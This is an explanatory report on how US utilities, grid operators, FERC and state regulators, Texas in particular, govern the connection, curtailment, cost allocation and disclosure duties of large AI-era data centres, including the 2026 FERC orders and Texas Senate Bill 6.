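# Who Controls Grid Access for Large Data Centres: Connection, Curtailment, Cost and Critical-Infrastructure Powers in Major Jurisdictions

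## What must happen before a large data centre can draw power from the grid?

A data centre is a building full of computer servers and the cooling and electrical equipment that keeps them running. The largest ones, which companies build to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, need hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and some need more than a thousand. Utilities, grid operators, regulators and local governments each make part of the decision on whether such a site can connect to the grid. They act under laws that mostly predate AI and were written to keep the power supply reliable, keep prices fair and control land use.

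These bodies now face requests for far more projects than anyone expects to be built. Requests from very large US users, mostly data centres, exceed 700 gigawatts across parts of the Midwest, the Mid-Atlantic and the South, according to the Reuters review in BNN Bloomberg's *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026). That is more than ten times what all US data centres are thought to use today, and Texas accounts for about 474 gigawatts of it. Regulators and consumer advocates suspect that many requests are duplicates or come from companies without the money or skill to complete their projects.

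### Units, wires and the bodies that run them

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures the quantity it uses over time. A data centre that draws 300 MW for one hour uses 300 MWh, and at that rate it would use about 2.6 million MWh in a year. Grid planners worry mostly about megawatts, because wires and power stations have to cope with the hour of highest demand.

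Most power stations feed electricity into the high-voltage transmission system, which carries it across regions. Substations then lower the voltage and pass the electricity to the distribution system, which supplies homes and shops. In the US, sites above roughly 20 MW generally connect directly to transmission, according to RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*. The voltage that separates the two systems varies by utility. California's three main private utilities set the boundary at 60, 69 and 115 kilovolts, according to *Speed to Power*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report (Kahrl and Frick, 2026). The boundary matters because different companies may own the wires on either side of it, and because in the US the states regulate distribution while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission.

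A utility delivers electricity to customers in a given territory and often owns the local wires. A grid operator balances supply and demand across a region, minute by minute. PJM does this for 13 states in the eastern US and the District of Columbia, and ERCOT does it for most of Texas. Regulators, usually called public utility commissions at the state level, approve the prices and terms of utility service.

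### From application to switch-on

The developer of a hypothetical 300 MW data centre in the United States needs land and the local planner's permission to build on it. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported in August 2026 that at least 81 US cities and counties had moratoria on data centres. The project may also need environmental permits from a state agency. None of these bodies can grant a grid connection, but any of them can prevent the data centre from being built.

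The developer sends the request for power to the local utility, which works with the owner of the transmission lines if that is a separate company. The request gives the location, the size in megawatts, the voltage and the date the developer wants supply. At 300 MW, the project is well above every threshold for special study that Kahrl and Frick collected. These range from 1 MW at Portland General Electric in Oregon to 75 MW in Texas and 80 MW for lower-voltage connections in New York. In Texas, the developer must also file a "load commissioning plan", a schedule of the steps by which the site will reach its peak demand, according to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025).

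Developers must pay fees and deposits early in the process. National Grid's *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections*, for example, lists a $150,000 deposit with the state's grid operator for one study, then $200,000 to $500,000 for the next. These sums are trivial compared with the cost of a 300 MW data centre, so they probably do little to deter speculators. Stricter financial conditions, such as upfront payments, seem to work better. BNN Bloomberg reports that major utilities have cut their forecasts of data centre demand after imposing them.

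Engineers at the transmission owner then study the request, typically in three rounds. A feasibility study gives a rough estimate of the cost and date, based on engineering judgement without full modelling. The system impact study determines what must be built. Engineers add the new 300 MW to a computer model of the network and simulate the hours when problems are most likely, such as the summer and winter peaks. If the simulated network breaches a reliability standard, for example because a line overloads, they design equipment to fix the problem. A facilities study turns the design into construction drawings and a firmer price. At National Grid, the impact study takes 6 to 12 months and the facilities study 9 to 15.

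Where there is a regional grid operator, it usually coordinates or checks this work. ERCOT has ten business days to comment on a draft study, can extend that by twenty, and has another ten to rule on the final version. Engineers often have to redo a study because a nearby project has advanced far enough that they must include it, and a single gigawatt-sized project can change the results. Some utilities therefore study nearby requests together, as a cluster. The studies do not normally cover whether the region has enough power stations to supply the site. RMI points out that this is handled through electricity markets and utilities' long-term resource plans.

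Our 300 MW site will need a physical link to the grid, made up of breakers, transformers, a short line and perhaps a new substation. The developer normally pays for all of this. The site may also need network upgrades, which strengthen the grid beyond the connection so that it can carry the extra power without harming other users. On a congested system, these upgrades can be far from the site, and who should pay for them is sharply disputed. Construction often takes longer than the studies. American Transmission Company, which owns lines in Wisconsin and Michigan, expects planning and study to take 6 to 18 months and any construction that extends a line to take 18 to 60 months, according to Kahrl and Frick, for a total of two to six and a half years.

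Before construction starts, the developer must sign a connection agreement ("interconnection agreement" in US usage), which sets the technical requirements, who builds what, and what each side pays. The developer usually also posts financial security in case it withdraws. *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* lists the requirements a utility may set, including data recording, emergency response, the ability to stay connected through brief voltage dips, and a right for the utility to monitor and enforce them. In Texas, a developer that has not signed and paid within 180 days risks losing its place.

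A grid connection lets the site use the wires, but the site also needs a supply contract for the electricity itself. Most large US customers buy at retail, from a utility or another supplier. Where a utility has a monopoly, it negotiates an electric service agreement with the customer, which states what the customer needs and how the utility will meet it. According to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Data Centers*, a regulator may review the agreement, or the tariff behind it, to protect other customers from the cost. A tariff is a legally binding document, filed by the utility and approved by the regulator, that sets the rates and conditions of service. In the thirteen states with fully competitive retail markets, the developer may be able to buy wholesale and arrange its own generation, though utilities and grid operators must still provide adequate wires.

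Even after the substation is built and the contracts are signed, the grid operator must approve energisation, the first flow of power to the site. Before the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, gives approval, the site must be in its control-room model, the instruments that report demand must be working, and a stability assessment must be complete. According to Utility Dive, 17 large projects in Texas lacked only this approval when they became subject to the governor's freeze on connections in August 2026.

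Power then arrives in stages. If a network upgrade is unfinished, the grid operator can hold the site to a lower limit, so a 300 MW data centre might open at 100 MW and wait for a new line before drawing the rest. ERCOT monitors consumption against the limit, and the transmission company needs ERCOT's written approval before letting the site draw more.

Ministers and governors have no regular role in the American process, but they can change it from outside, as in the Texas freeze. In October 2025 the US Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting loads above 20 MW, as FERC records on its case page. The following June, FERC declined to take over the process from the states, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

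### Firm service, curtailment and on-site power

By default, the 300 MW site would get firm service. Planners work out what generation and wires would meet its demand in every hour of the year, and the utility builds whatever is missing, which is a major reason connection takes so long. Under non-firm service, the customer accepts cuts to its supply when the grid is short of capacity, and in return may connect sooner or pay less. US generators have long been able to choose between firm and non-firm service, but in early 2026 Kahrl and Frick found no well-defined non-firm transmission service for loads anywhere in the country. By then FERC had told PJM to create one for data centres that share a site with a power plant, and in June 2026 it ordered grid operators to provide transmission service for flexible large loads.

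Non-firm service goes further than demand response, the older practice of rewarding customers who cut back on request. Planners still build capacity for a factory in a demand response scheme, and the scheme limits how often and for how long the factory must cut its use. They would build no capacity for a fully non-firm load, and its cuts could be long and frequent when capacity was tight.

Curtailment is an instruction to a particular customer to reduce or stop its draw, normally on terms the customer accepted beforehand. (FERC also uses the word for cuts in a power station's output.) Load shedding is the involuntary disconnection of customers, often whole districts at a time, to prevent the rest of the system from collapsing. A data centre on non-firm service might expect curtailment on a few very hot afternoons a year. Load shedding can also affect customers with firm service, because it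 is an emergency measure that does not require their consent.

A developer can reduce its exposure by bringing its own generation. Behind-the-meter supply comes from equipment on the customer's side of the utility meter. Co-location puts the data centre at a power plant and serves it through the plant's grid connection. In an example from Kahrl and Frick that matches our site, a 300 MW load has 250 MW of generation behind its connection point. While the generators run, the site needs only 50 MW from the grid, and its owner may well accept curtailment of 50 MW where it would refuse curtailment of 300 MW. But if the generators fail at a bad moment, the site could draw 300 MW from a grid planned for 50 MW, and other customers would bear the risk. A developer that wants planners to use the lower figure has to commit to staying under it.

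Grid operators have historically had little ability to monitor or control generation behind the meter, and there may soon be much more of it. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that grid delays in the US and Europe have led developers to plan their own gas-fired plants, many as a stopgap until their sites are connected. A site that never connects avoids most of the controls imposed through the grid, though it still needs land and permits.

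### Why a utility cannot simply refuse

American law gives a utility little room to refuse a data centre, because utilities have a duty to serve. *Utilities' Duty to Serve in an Era of End-Use Electrification* (Jermyn and Zimmerman, 2025) traces this duty to English common law on mills and ferries. These businesses needed so much capital that competition was impractical, and a lone owner could overcharge people or turn them away. Judges therefore required anyone who held such a monopoly to serve all comers. American courts applied the rule to railways, then to water, gas and telephone companies, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court confirmed that states could regulate the prices of private businesses "affected with a public interest". Every state now has a statute on the duty to serve. Alaska's, which appears in the Building Decarbonization Coalition's *Obligation to Serve in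 Every State*, requires service "without unreasonable interruption or delay".

In its modern form, the duty requires a utility to extend adequate service to new customers in its territory and to keep providing it. The duty covers only reasonable extensions, but they need not be profitable. In 1917 the Supreme Court held that a gas company could not "pick and choose" the profitable parts of its territory. What counts as reasonable for a new 300 MW customer is much less clear. Jermyn and Zimmerman confine their analysis to local distribution and note that loads on the transmission system raise different questions. They also ask whether the duty includes timeliness, which may matter most to a data centre because a utility can make it wait six years for a connection without refusing one.

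The ban on undue discrimination developed alongside the duty to serve. Railways used to give favoured shippers such as Standard Oil lower rates in exchange for all their business, and state courts held that a common carrier had to treat its customers equally. The ban covers only undue discrimination, so utilities may still sort customers into classes with different rates, provided the classes rest on relevant shared characteristics. A special rule for every site above 75 MW is fairly easy to defend, because big sites strain the grid in ways that small ones do not. A rule aimed only at sites that train AI models would probably need an electrical justification, for instance that their demand swings unusually fast.

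PowerHouse Hillwood, which plans a data centre in Illinois, told FERC in 2026 that the utility ComEd was abusing its monopoly in a dispute over the timing of a security deposit. The company argued that FERC has rules against such conduct when a generator seeks a connection, but no equivalent for large loads.

### Seven powers over a large load

Public bodies and the utilities they regulate have seven kinds of legal power over a large data centre. The table shows who usually holds each one in the United States.

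| Power | What its holder can do | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Grant or withhold a connection, a supply contract or permission to energise | Utility, grid operator, regulator; local planner for the site itself |
| Condition | Attach terms, such as equipment standards or a cap on demand | Utility, grid operator, regulator |
| Delay | Hold a project back through study, queue order or a moratorium | Grid operator, utility, state or local government |
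| Curtail | Order a particular customer to draw less, or nothing | Grid operator, utility |
| Require disclosure | Demand facts about the site, its owner, its equipment or its electricity use | Grid operator, utility, regulator |
| Allocate cost | Decide who pays for new wires and power stations | State and federal regulators |
| Designate | Give the site a special legal status as critical infrastructure | National or state government |

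Delaying a project seldom requires a formal decision against anyone. A repeated study or a missing transformer holds up a project as surely as a moratorium does, and is harder for a developer to challenge in court. A government can designate a data centre as critical infrastructure years after it opens, and designation is not one of the steps between application and switch-on. The status may bring the owner protection, new duties or official intervention in how it runs the site.

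## How is authority over data-centre connections divided between Washington and the US states?

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides regulation of electricity between the federal government and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to companies that will resell the electricity. The states regulate retail sales, local distribution wires and power stations. Under the act, federal regulation extends "only to those matters which are not subject to regulation by the States".

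A large data centre involves both state and federal jurisdiction. The 300 MW site from the previous section buys its electricity at retail, which states regulate, but takes delivery from high-voltage lines in an interstate network, which FERC regulates. FERC has regulated the connection of power stations to those lines for more than twenty years, and has ruled on some connections for wholesale buyers. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* reports that the Department of Energy has acknowledged that FERC historically avoided claiming the same authority over large customers.

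The table follows the division that FERC described to PJM in FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

| Matter | Regulator |
|---|---|
| Price and terms of interstate transmission | FERC |
| Studies of whether the transmission system can serve a new large load | FERC (exclusively, in its own view) |
| Connection of power stations to the transmission system | FERC |
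| Price and terms of the retail sale to a data centre | State |
| Which companies may make that sale | State |
| Site and construction of the data centre | State and local government |
| Mix of power stations within the state | State |
| Division of transmission charges among retail customers | State |
| Other terms for connecting a retail customer to transmission lines | Unsettled |

FERC's rules usually apply to a data centre indirectly, because the utility or retail supplier that serves the site normally buys transmission service under the federal tariff. A data centre can buy that service itself only where state law or a voluntary offer from the utility allows "unbundled" service, in which customers pay for delivery separately from electricity. FERC's conditions for serving a large load therefore mostly bind the supplier, which has to pass them on by contract.

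### Two ways to change a tariff

FERC exercises most of its power through tariffs, and the Federal Power Act provides two ways to change them. Under section 205, a utility or grid operator proposes a change, and FERC accepts it if it is just, reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. The proposal need not be the best available, and FERC cannot replace it with a fundamentally different design. Under section 206, FERC acts on its own initiative or on a complaint. It must first find that the existing tariff is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, and it can then write the replacement itself.

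FERC often opens a section 206 case with a "show cause" order, in which it explains why it suspects a tariff is unlawful and requires the grid operator to defend the tariff or propose a fix. Grid operators have good reason to respond with a section 205 filing, because that lets them write the first draft of the new terms. Commissioner David LaCerte reminded PJM of this advantage in June 2026 and warned that FERC would dictate the solution if PJM's own filing fell short.

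FERC rules on general terms of service and on some individual contracts that utilities file. Neither route requires it to approve each data centre.

### The Energy Secretary's proposal

Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act also lets the Secretary of Energy propose rules to FERC, which must consider them but makes the final decision. Secretary Chris Wright used this power on 23 October 2025 to send FERC an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a document that asks for comments before an agency drafts a rule.

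For loads above 20 MW, Wright proposed standard study deposits, joint studies of new loads and new power stations, and a requirement that each large load pay in full for the network upgrades it needed. FERC asked commenters whether loads that agree to curtailment should be studied faster, perhaps within 60 days, and whether customers should recover the cost of upgrades through credits over time.

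The proposal rests on the department's argument that connecting a large load to the interstate transmission system is part of open-access transmission service, so FERC can set minimum terms for it across the country. The states would keep their authority over retail sales and the siting of power stations. State regulators opposed the proposal, which drew more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties, White & Case reports. NYISO (2025), New York's grid operator, asked FERC to clarify its jurisdiction so that operators could proceed with their own reforms. As an example of the questions that kept arising, it cited a tariff from the power supplier Tri-State that FERC had rejected earlier that year.

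### Data centres beside power plants

FERC was already working on a narrower version of the problem. In February 2025 it had opened a section 206 case against PJM, whose tariff was unclear about how a data centre at a power plant could get service. On 18 December 2025 FERC found the tariff unjust and unreasonable and ordered PJM to rewrite it.

FERC had a fairly secure legal basis for its order on co-location in PJM because a power station was involved. It held that it keeps jurisdiction over a generator's connection even when a data centre sits behind it. It also held that co-location necessarily involves transmission service, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that the states kept their authority over retail terms, generator siting and the generation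 mix, so developers still have to follow state laws on who may sell them electricity.

The order offers a choice of transmission services, which work differently for a 300 MW data centre with 250 MW of generation on site:

- **Network service** is PJM's standard firm product. The supplier could take it for the full 300 MW, with an interim non-firm version until the necessary network upgrades are complete.
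- **Firm contract demand** reserves a fixed amount, such as 50 MW. PJM has no obligation to serve the site above that amount.
- **Non-firm contract demand** lets the supplier pay for transmission as needed. PJM has no obligation to serve the site when the grid has no spare capacity.

Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers* describes these obligations. Whichever service it uses, a co-located load must also pay towards two grid-wide services: regulation, which corrects small imbalances between supply and demand, and black start, which restores power after a total blackout.

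A site on the interim service or either contract service needs control equipment that keeps its draw within the approved level, even if its main generators fail. The data centre must then cut its computing load or switch to batteries or backup generators.

PJM filed its new tariff language in February 2026. On 18 June, FERC accepted some of it, rejected the rest and set certain prices and terms for the new services. It also set aside part of its own December order and gave PJM 60 days to file again, according to FERC's summary (2026).

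### The six orders of June 2026

The same day, FERC sent show cause orders to the six regional transmission organisations (RTOs) under its authority. An RTO runs a region's transmission system and electricity markets under a federal tariff. The six are PJM, MISO in the central US, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) on the Great Plains, and the operators for California, New York and New England.

The orders suggest a common definition of a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. The definition excludes co-located loads, which have separate rules, and many sites that Wright's 20 MW threshold would have covered.

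FERC named five areas for reform. It wanted clearer procedures for studying large loads and more protection for other customers from having to pay for them, including cost recovery agreements that commit a supplier to pay even if its data centre never opens. It also wanted rules for co-location, new services for flexible loads, and faster studies of power stations that serve a large load nearby. PJM's order omits co-location because of the separate case.

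These findings were all preliminary. FERC told each operator either to justify a tariff that lacks such provisions or to propose suitable ones, and it allowed for regional differences. It also said the reforms should apply to future service and disrupt existing contracts as little as possible, so data centres with completed agreements may not be subject to many of the new terms.

FERC considered it reasonable to finish a study within 60 to 90 days, including a list of upgrades and a non-binding estimate of their cost. Compared with the studies at National Grid in New York, a 90-day limit would save a developer a year or more, but it would not shorten construction. FERC partly addresses this delay by making operators consider equipment that gets more capacity out of existing lines, such as sensors that adjust a line's limit to the weather. Suppliers told FERC that this equipment often takes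 one to three years to deploy. Operators could still choose conventional upgrades if they explained why.

The proposed operating requirements would give grid operators much more control over data centres. FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff did not require hourly demand forecasts, telemetry (live measurements sent to the control room) or sensors fast enough to catch swings in demand that conventional instruments miss. FERC also brought up limits on how fast a site may change its demand, and rules for staying connected through brief disturbances.

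FERC went further by proposing that the supplier be required to let PJM disconnect a large load remotely from its control room when reliability requires it, and to pay for the equipment. The tariff would define when PJM could do this, such as in an emergency that threatens to damage transmission equipment. FERC also wanted these duties in the service agreement, because PJM might otherwise be unable to enforce them. The order justifies remote disconnection on reliability grounds, though the same equipment could be used to disconnect a load for any other reason.

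Chairman Laura Swett defended using six separate orders instead of a national rule mainly by arguing that they would be faster. FERC had begun work on an earlier rule for connecting generators in July 2021, and grid operators were still completing compliance in June 2026. Individual orders also suit regions with different markets. But White & Case questions whether a record built for a general rulemaking can support findings against six particular tariffs. Commissioner Judy Chang pointed out that section 206 cases restrict private communication with interested parties, including state regulators, so FERC will find it harder to discuss the reforms informally with the officials whose authority they affect.

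### How far does federal authority reach?

FERC asserted exclusive authority over how transmission providers study service to large loads. It did not adopt the department's broad claim, and said that it "need not comprehensively address" the other aspects of connecting those loads.

The federal argument starts with the Supreme Court's decision in *New York v. FERC* (2002), which held that FERC's power over interstate transmission is not limited to wholesale service. FERC also has authority over practices that directly affect the rates it regulates. A study of a new data centre determines which network upgrades the grid needs, and the cost of those upgrades goes into federal transmission rates, so FERC concludes that it can regulate the study. The department goes further and treats the connection itself as part of transmission service, much as FERC already treats a generator's connection.

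The states base their claim on the data centre being a retail customer, since the act leaves retail sales, local distribution and generation to them. State law also requires their utilities to serve it. According to Commissioner David Rosner, regulators in more than half of the country have already approved special tariffs for large loads. The argument from cost is also hard to limit, because almost anything a very large customer does affects the cost of transmission. A loose reading of "directly affect" would therefore leave the states with little authority.

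FERC's narrow claim of authority over studies looks fairly strong, because the studies are closely tied to transmission rates. Its operating requirements are more open to legal challenge. If a federal tariff sets how fast a retail customer may change its demand and when an operator may disconnect it, much of the practical relationship between customer and utility comes under federal control. FERC can reply that the duties formally fall on the supplier, which takes transmission service under a federal tariff. The courts will probably not settle the point until FERC turns its preliminary findings into final orders.

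FERC could also decide to claim more authority. LaCerte wrote that he was "prepared to play jurisdictional hardball" if grid operators failed to produce adequate reforms, but Chang hoped the narrower approach would reassure the states and invited them to say if it did not.

### Curtailment when power stations are scarce

A region can have enough wires to connect a new data centre but too few power stations to supply it. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres. Grid operators have sought ways to connect such customers before enough new generation is ready, and FERC has treated two of their plans very differently.

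The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission accepted the Southwest Power Pool's (SPP) plan on 5 June 2026. Under "conditional high impact large load service", SPP delivers power to a large load when the grid can provide it, and may curtail or interrupt the supply. The supplier can use the service for up to seven years while it secures enough generation, waits for network upgrades, or both. The time limit is meant to push the supplier towards firm service. In SPP's region, the service filled the gap that Kahrl and Frick had identified.

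FERC had already approved SPP's rules for these customers in January 2026. The rules cover loads of at least 50 MW on SPP's higher-voltage lines, or 10 MW at 69 kilovolts and below. They require live data and a remote disconnection capability. They also normally prevent a site from changing its demand by more than 20 MW a minute, so a 300 MW data centre would need at least 15 minutes to go from zero to full power. SPP also offers a quicker connection for power stations that serve only one large load and are within two substations of it.

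PJM's plan fared worse, and FERC rejected most of it on 9 October 2026. The plan grew out of a "connect and manage" approach that PJM's board backed in January, which would require some new large loads to accept curtailment before PJM called on its pre-emergency demand response. Customers could also bring new generation to match their demand. The rejected parts included the interim service and the "bring your own new capacity" rules. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC said curtailing large loads without matching new generation intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory.

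Both objections follow from the division of powers. States have authority over resource planning and the generation mix, and a rule that exposes a retail customer to curtailment unless someone builds a new power station comes close to requiring new generation. The discrimination objection arises because two 300 MW data centres could place the same strain on the grid at the same time, yet PJM would curtail only the one without new generation. PJM would have to show that this difference justifies worse service.

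It is less obvious why SPP's service survived, since it also covers customers that lack generation. The most likely explanation is that suppliers request SPP's conditional service voluntarily, as a temporary route to firm service, whereas PJM's approach would have imposed curtailment on some customers. Grid operators seem to be on safer legal ground when they offer a faster connection in exchange for flexibility than when they make flexibility compulsory.

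In January the governors of all 13 PJM states joined the White House in calling for data centres to bring new capacity, agree to curtailment, or have their suppliers pay for capacity that PJM would buy. This support did not solve PJM's problem, because FERC has only the jurisdiction Congress gave it, and governors cannot enlarge that by agreeing with a policy.

FERC also denied a request from PJM's market monitor, an independent body that watches for abuses in PJM's markets, to establish that PJM could reject large loads it could not serve reliably. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* records protests from power companies and environmental groups, which argued that the request was too vague and would impinge on state jurisdiction. PJM therefore has considerable influence over when and how a data centre connects, but it did not get a general power to refuse connections.

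### What the grid operators filed in November

The grid operators filed their main response to FERC's June orders on 16 November 2026. FERC had given them 60 days to answer, with an extension of up to 90 more, and they appear to have used nearly all of that time. PJM proposed to study new loads and new power stations in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency.

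Reports differ on how many operators filed. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) counted five by 19 November. *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026) says that all six made section 205 filings between 13 and 19 November. New York's operator may account for the difference, because in July it was aiming to file around March 2027, according to a memo by the law firm Day Pitney.

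PJM's one-year review is at least four times as long as the study period that FERC had called reasonable. A joint study could still save time overall, because a power station close to a data centre can reduce the need for new lines, and separate studies may miss this. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) argues on behalf of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large customers, that the plan would slow both new generation and new customer connections. The association's members have an obvious interest in fast connections, but FERC will have to explain any decision to accept a year after proposing 90 days.

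MISO had already proposed a rule aimed more specifically at computing. It defines a large load as one above 50 MW, and a "computational load" as a large load with at least 25 MW of demand from information technology equipment. The separate class lets MISO direct certain requirements at data centres (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). The class depends on the type of equipment and its demand, so the rule would treat an AI training site and an ordinary cloud data centre alike if their electrical characteristics matched.

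### Outside the six regions

The June orders do not cover large parts of the country. Swett said the six RTOs cover nearly two-thirds of the electricity demand subject to FERC's rates. Most of the rest is in the Southeast and the West, where a single utility often owns the lines, studies new customers and sells them electricity at a state-approved price. FERC regulates interstate transmission there too, but it has not told those utilities to adopt 90-day studies, telemetry, remote disconnection or non-firm service for large loads.

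FERC kept the docket for Wright's proposal open and could still issue a rule for these areas. For now, it is relying on utilities outside the RTOs to file reforms voluntarily, as Swett and Rosner both invited them to do. A utility can ignore the invitation unless FERC opens a section 206 case against it.

Another gap in FERC's authority is that the Federal Power Act exempts city-owned utilities and many electric cooperatives from much of its regulation. For example, FERC could not order Cleveland's municipal utility or the East Kentucky Power Cooperative to respond to the PJM order, although both own transmission lines in the region. FERC can still review their charges where these form part of PJM's tariff, but outside an RTO it has no regional tariff through which to do so.

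Most of Texas is outside this system because wholesale sales within the ERCOT region do not count as interstate commerce under the Federal Power Act. The state therefore regulates both the wholesale and retail markets, and can make many of the decisions that other states have to share with FERC.

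## What can a US state do, and how far has Texas gone?

Texas has more freedom than most states to set terms for data centres because FERC does not regulate rates on most of its grid. Federal reliability standards and emergency orders still apply. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) oversees ERCOT, so it can require curtailment without the jurisdictional problem PJM faced at FERC.

Texas also has a statute, Senate Bill 6 (*S.B. No. 6*), that covers most of the seven powers. It passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 103 to 25, and took effect in June 2025. It lets the state set conditions for large customers, curtail them, charge them, demand information from them and, in some cases, refuse them. It does not give data centres special status as critical infrastructure.

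The act requires the PUCT to write connection standards that support business development while limiting stranded costs (the cost of equipment that goes unused) and keeping the system reliable. A rule designed only to keep data centres out of Texas would be hard to reconcile with the first aim.

### What a developer must disclose and pay

The standards apply to any new or expanded connection that would take the total load at a single site above 75 MW. A 30 MW expansion of a 50 MW data centre is therefore covered. Under the act, the PUCT can lower the threshold if it finds this necessary, but cannot raise it.

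A developer must tell the utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. Without this disclosure, if a company asked three Texas utilities for 300 MW each but intended to build only once, planners might prepare for 900 MW. The developer can withhold or anonymise commercially sensitive details, and the utility may share the information only with the PUCT and ERCOT. The duty covers only requests within Texas, so a company does not have to disclose a rival site in Ohio.

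Developers must also show that they control the site, through ownership, a lease or another legal interest that the PUCT accepts. They must make a financial commitment towards the transmission equipment they need, for example by posting security at a set dollar amount per megawatt or paying for equipment in advance. A developer that posts per-megawatt security gets it back, after paying any debts, as its demand grows on schedule and it keeps operating. It also gets a refund if it withdraws or the capacity goes to someone else.

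ERCOT can obtain the information that utilities collect under these standards, but the act exempts customer-specific details from the state's public-records law. City-owned utilities and electric cooperatives may add their own requirements, and the PUCT cannot stop them.

On 18 September 2026, the PUCT adopted the connection rule, which it had proposed as section 25.194 of its regulations. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reported that the commission had softened the rule considerably since its March draft. The table takes the draft's refund terms from Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas issues proposed rules for large load interconnections* and the rest from Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026).

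| Term | March 2026 draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable charge for capacity | $50,000 per MW | None |
| Fee for the first study | Rises with the size of the project | $100,000 for every project |
| When the utility must report unused capacity to ERCOT | After the customer misses a milestone by six months | After the customer falls 24 months behind schedule |
| Security left after the customer's debts | 20% returned, 80% forfeited | All returned |

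The draft would have charged a 300 MW data centre a non-refundable $15 million. The final rule leaves a $100,000 study fee, the minimum the act allows. The longer deadline may matter more, because a stalled project can now hold capacity for two years beyond its schedule before its utility has to tell ERCOT. The utility then has 60 days to use the customer's security to settle its debts and return the balance.

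The final rule removes the two terms that would have cost a speculator most, although a developer that has posted security still has money tied up and may owe some of it if it withdraws after the utility has started work. Tougher financial conditions seem to be what drives speculative requests out of other utilities' queues, so Texas has probably weakened its best way of screening them out. The PUCT kept the option to change the study fee once it has better data on study costs.

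### Backup generators and emergency cuts

Most large data centres keep generators on site in case the grid fails. Senate Bill 6 requires a connected customer to report generators that cannot export power to the grid but can serve at least half of the site's demand. The utility passes the details to ERCOT.

When power runs short, ERCOT can direct the utility to make a data centre either start these generators or cut its load. It can do this once it has used the other services available in its market, apart from those that stabilise the grid's frequency. ERCOT sets the trigger point, which can fall before or during an energy emergency alert (its formal warning that reserves are low), and notifies the customers concerned. The act does not waive emissions limits, so a site whose air permit restricts its diesel generators might have to shut down computers instead.

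The act also requires utilities to have a protocol for curtailing customers that connect at transmission voltage during load shedding, which it calls "firm load shed". Any equipment this needs must be in place before the customer connects. The requirement applies to customers that connected after 31 December 2025, except critical gas facilities and certain industrial sites that already have critical status. Utility Dive links this power to Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when millions of households lost electricity while nearby industrial sites kept running. It says the programme applies at 75 MW and above, but the act sets no minimum size for this duty.

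The 75 MW minimum applies to a voluntary scheme in the same section. The Texas Legislature told the PUCT to have ERCOT pay large customers to reduce demand ahead of an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. Customers that already cut their use when wholesale prices rise cannot take part, presumably because ERCOT would be paying for reductions it would get anyway.

The PUCT has also approved standards for how large computing sites must respond to voltage and frequency disturbances. An industry representative called the standards a "dangerous precedent" and threatened to sue if they imposed substantive requirements on her members, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. She argued that ERCOT lacked the expertise to set requirements for gas export terminals or chip factories.

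Floyd Walker, a lawyer on the PUCT's staff, replied that regulating a data centre's electrical infrastructure is different from regulating the data centre. He compared it to rules on home wiring, which affect homeowners without regulating the homeowners themselves. The analogy works well for equipment that protects the grid from a sudden loss of load, but it would not fit a rule about which AI models a company may train.

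### ERCOT's batch study

Before ERCOT can apply most of these rules to a new site, it has to work out whether the grid can serve the site. The number of requests has made this very difficult. According to Henry, in *Large Load Update*, demand under study rose from just under 72 gigawatts to more than 200 in 11 months, and 80 of the projects were each expected to draw more than a gigawatt. Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, put the queue at 438 gigawatts by June 2026, almost 90% of it for data centres.

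On 18 June the PUCT approved a new process in which ERCOT studies many projects together, as some utilities already did with clusters. For the first group, called Batch Zero, ERCOT first classifies the applicants to decide which projects belong, then studies what transmission the group needs.

The process gives developers some choice over how much they depend on the grid. A customer can generate some or all of its own power. One version of this arrangement, the "withdrawal-limited private use network", sets a firm cap on the net power the site may draw from the grid. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, customers can also connect by agreeing to let ERCOT curtail them when local lines are congested. A site with no grid connection generally falls outside the process, though it may still have to register with the PUCT.

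ERCOT expected to tell applicants in August whether their projects were in Batch Zero. The governor's audit intervened before it could do so.

### One wind farm and two data centres

Senate Bill 6 gives the PUCT its clearest power to refuse a data centre that wants to share a connection with an existing power station. The law calls this a net metering arrangement, because the meter records the difference between what the power station produces and what the data centre consumes. The rule generally covers power stations registered as stand-alone generators by 1 September 2025.

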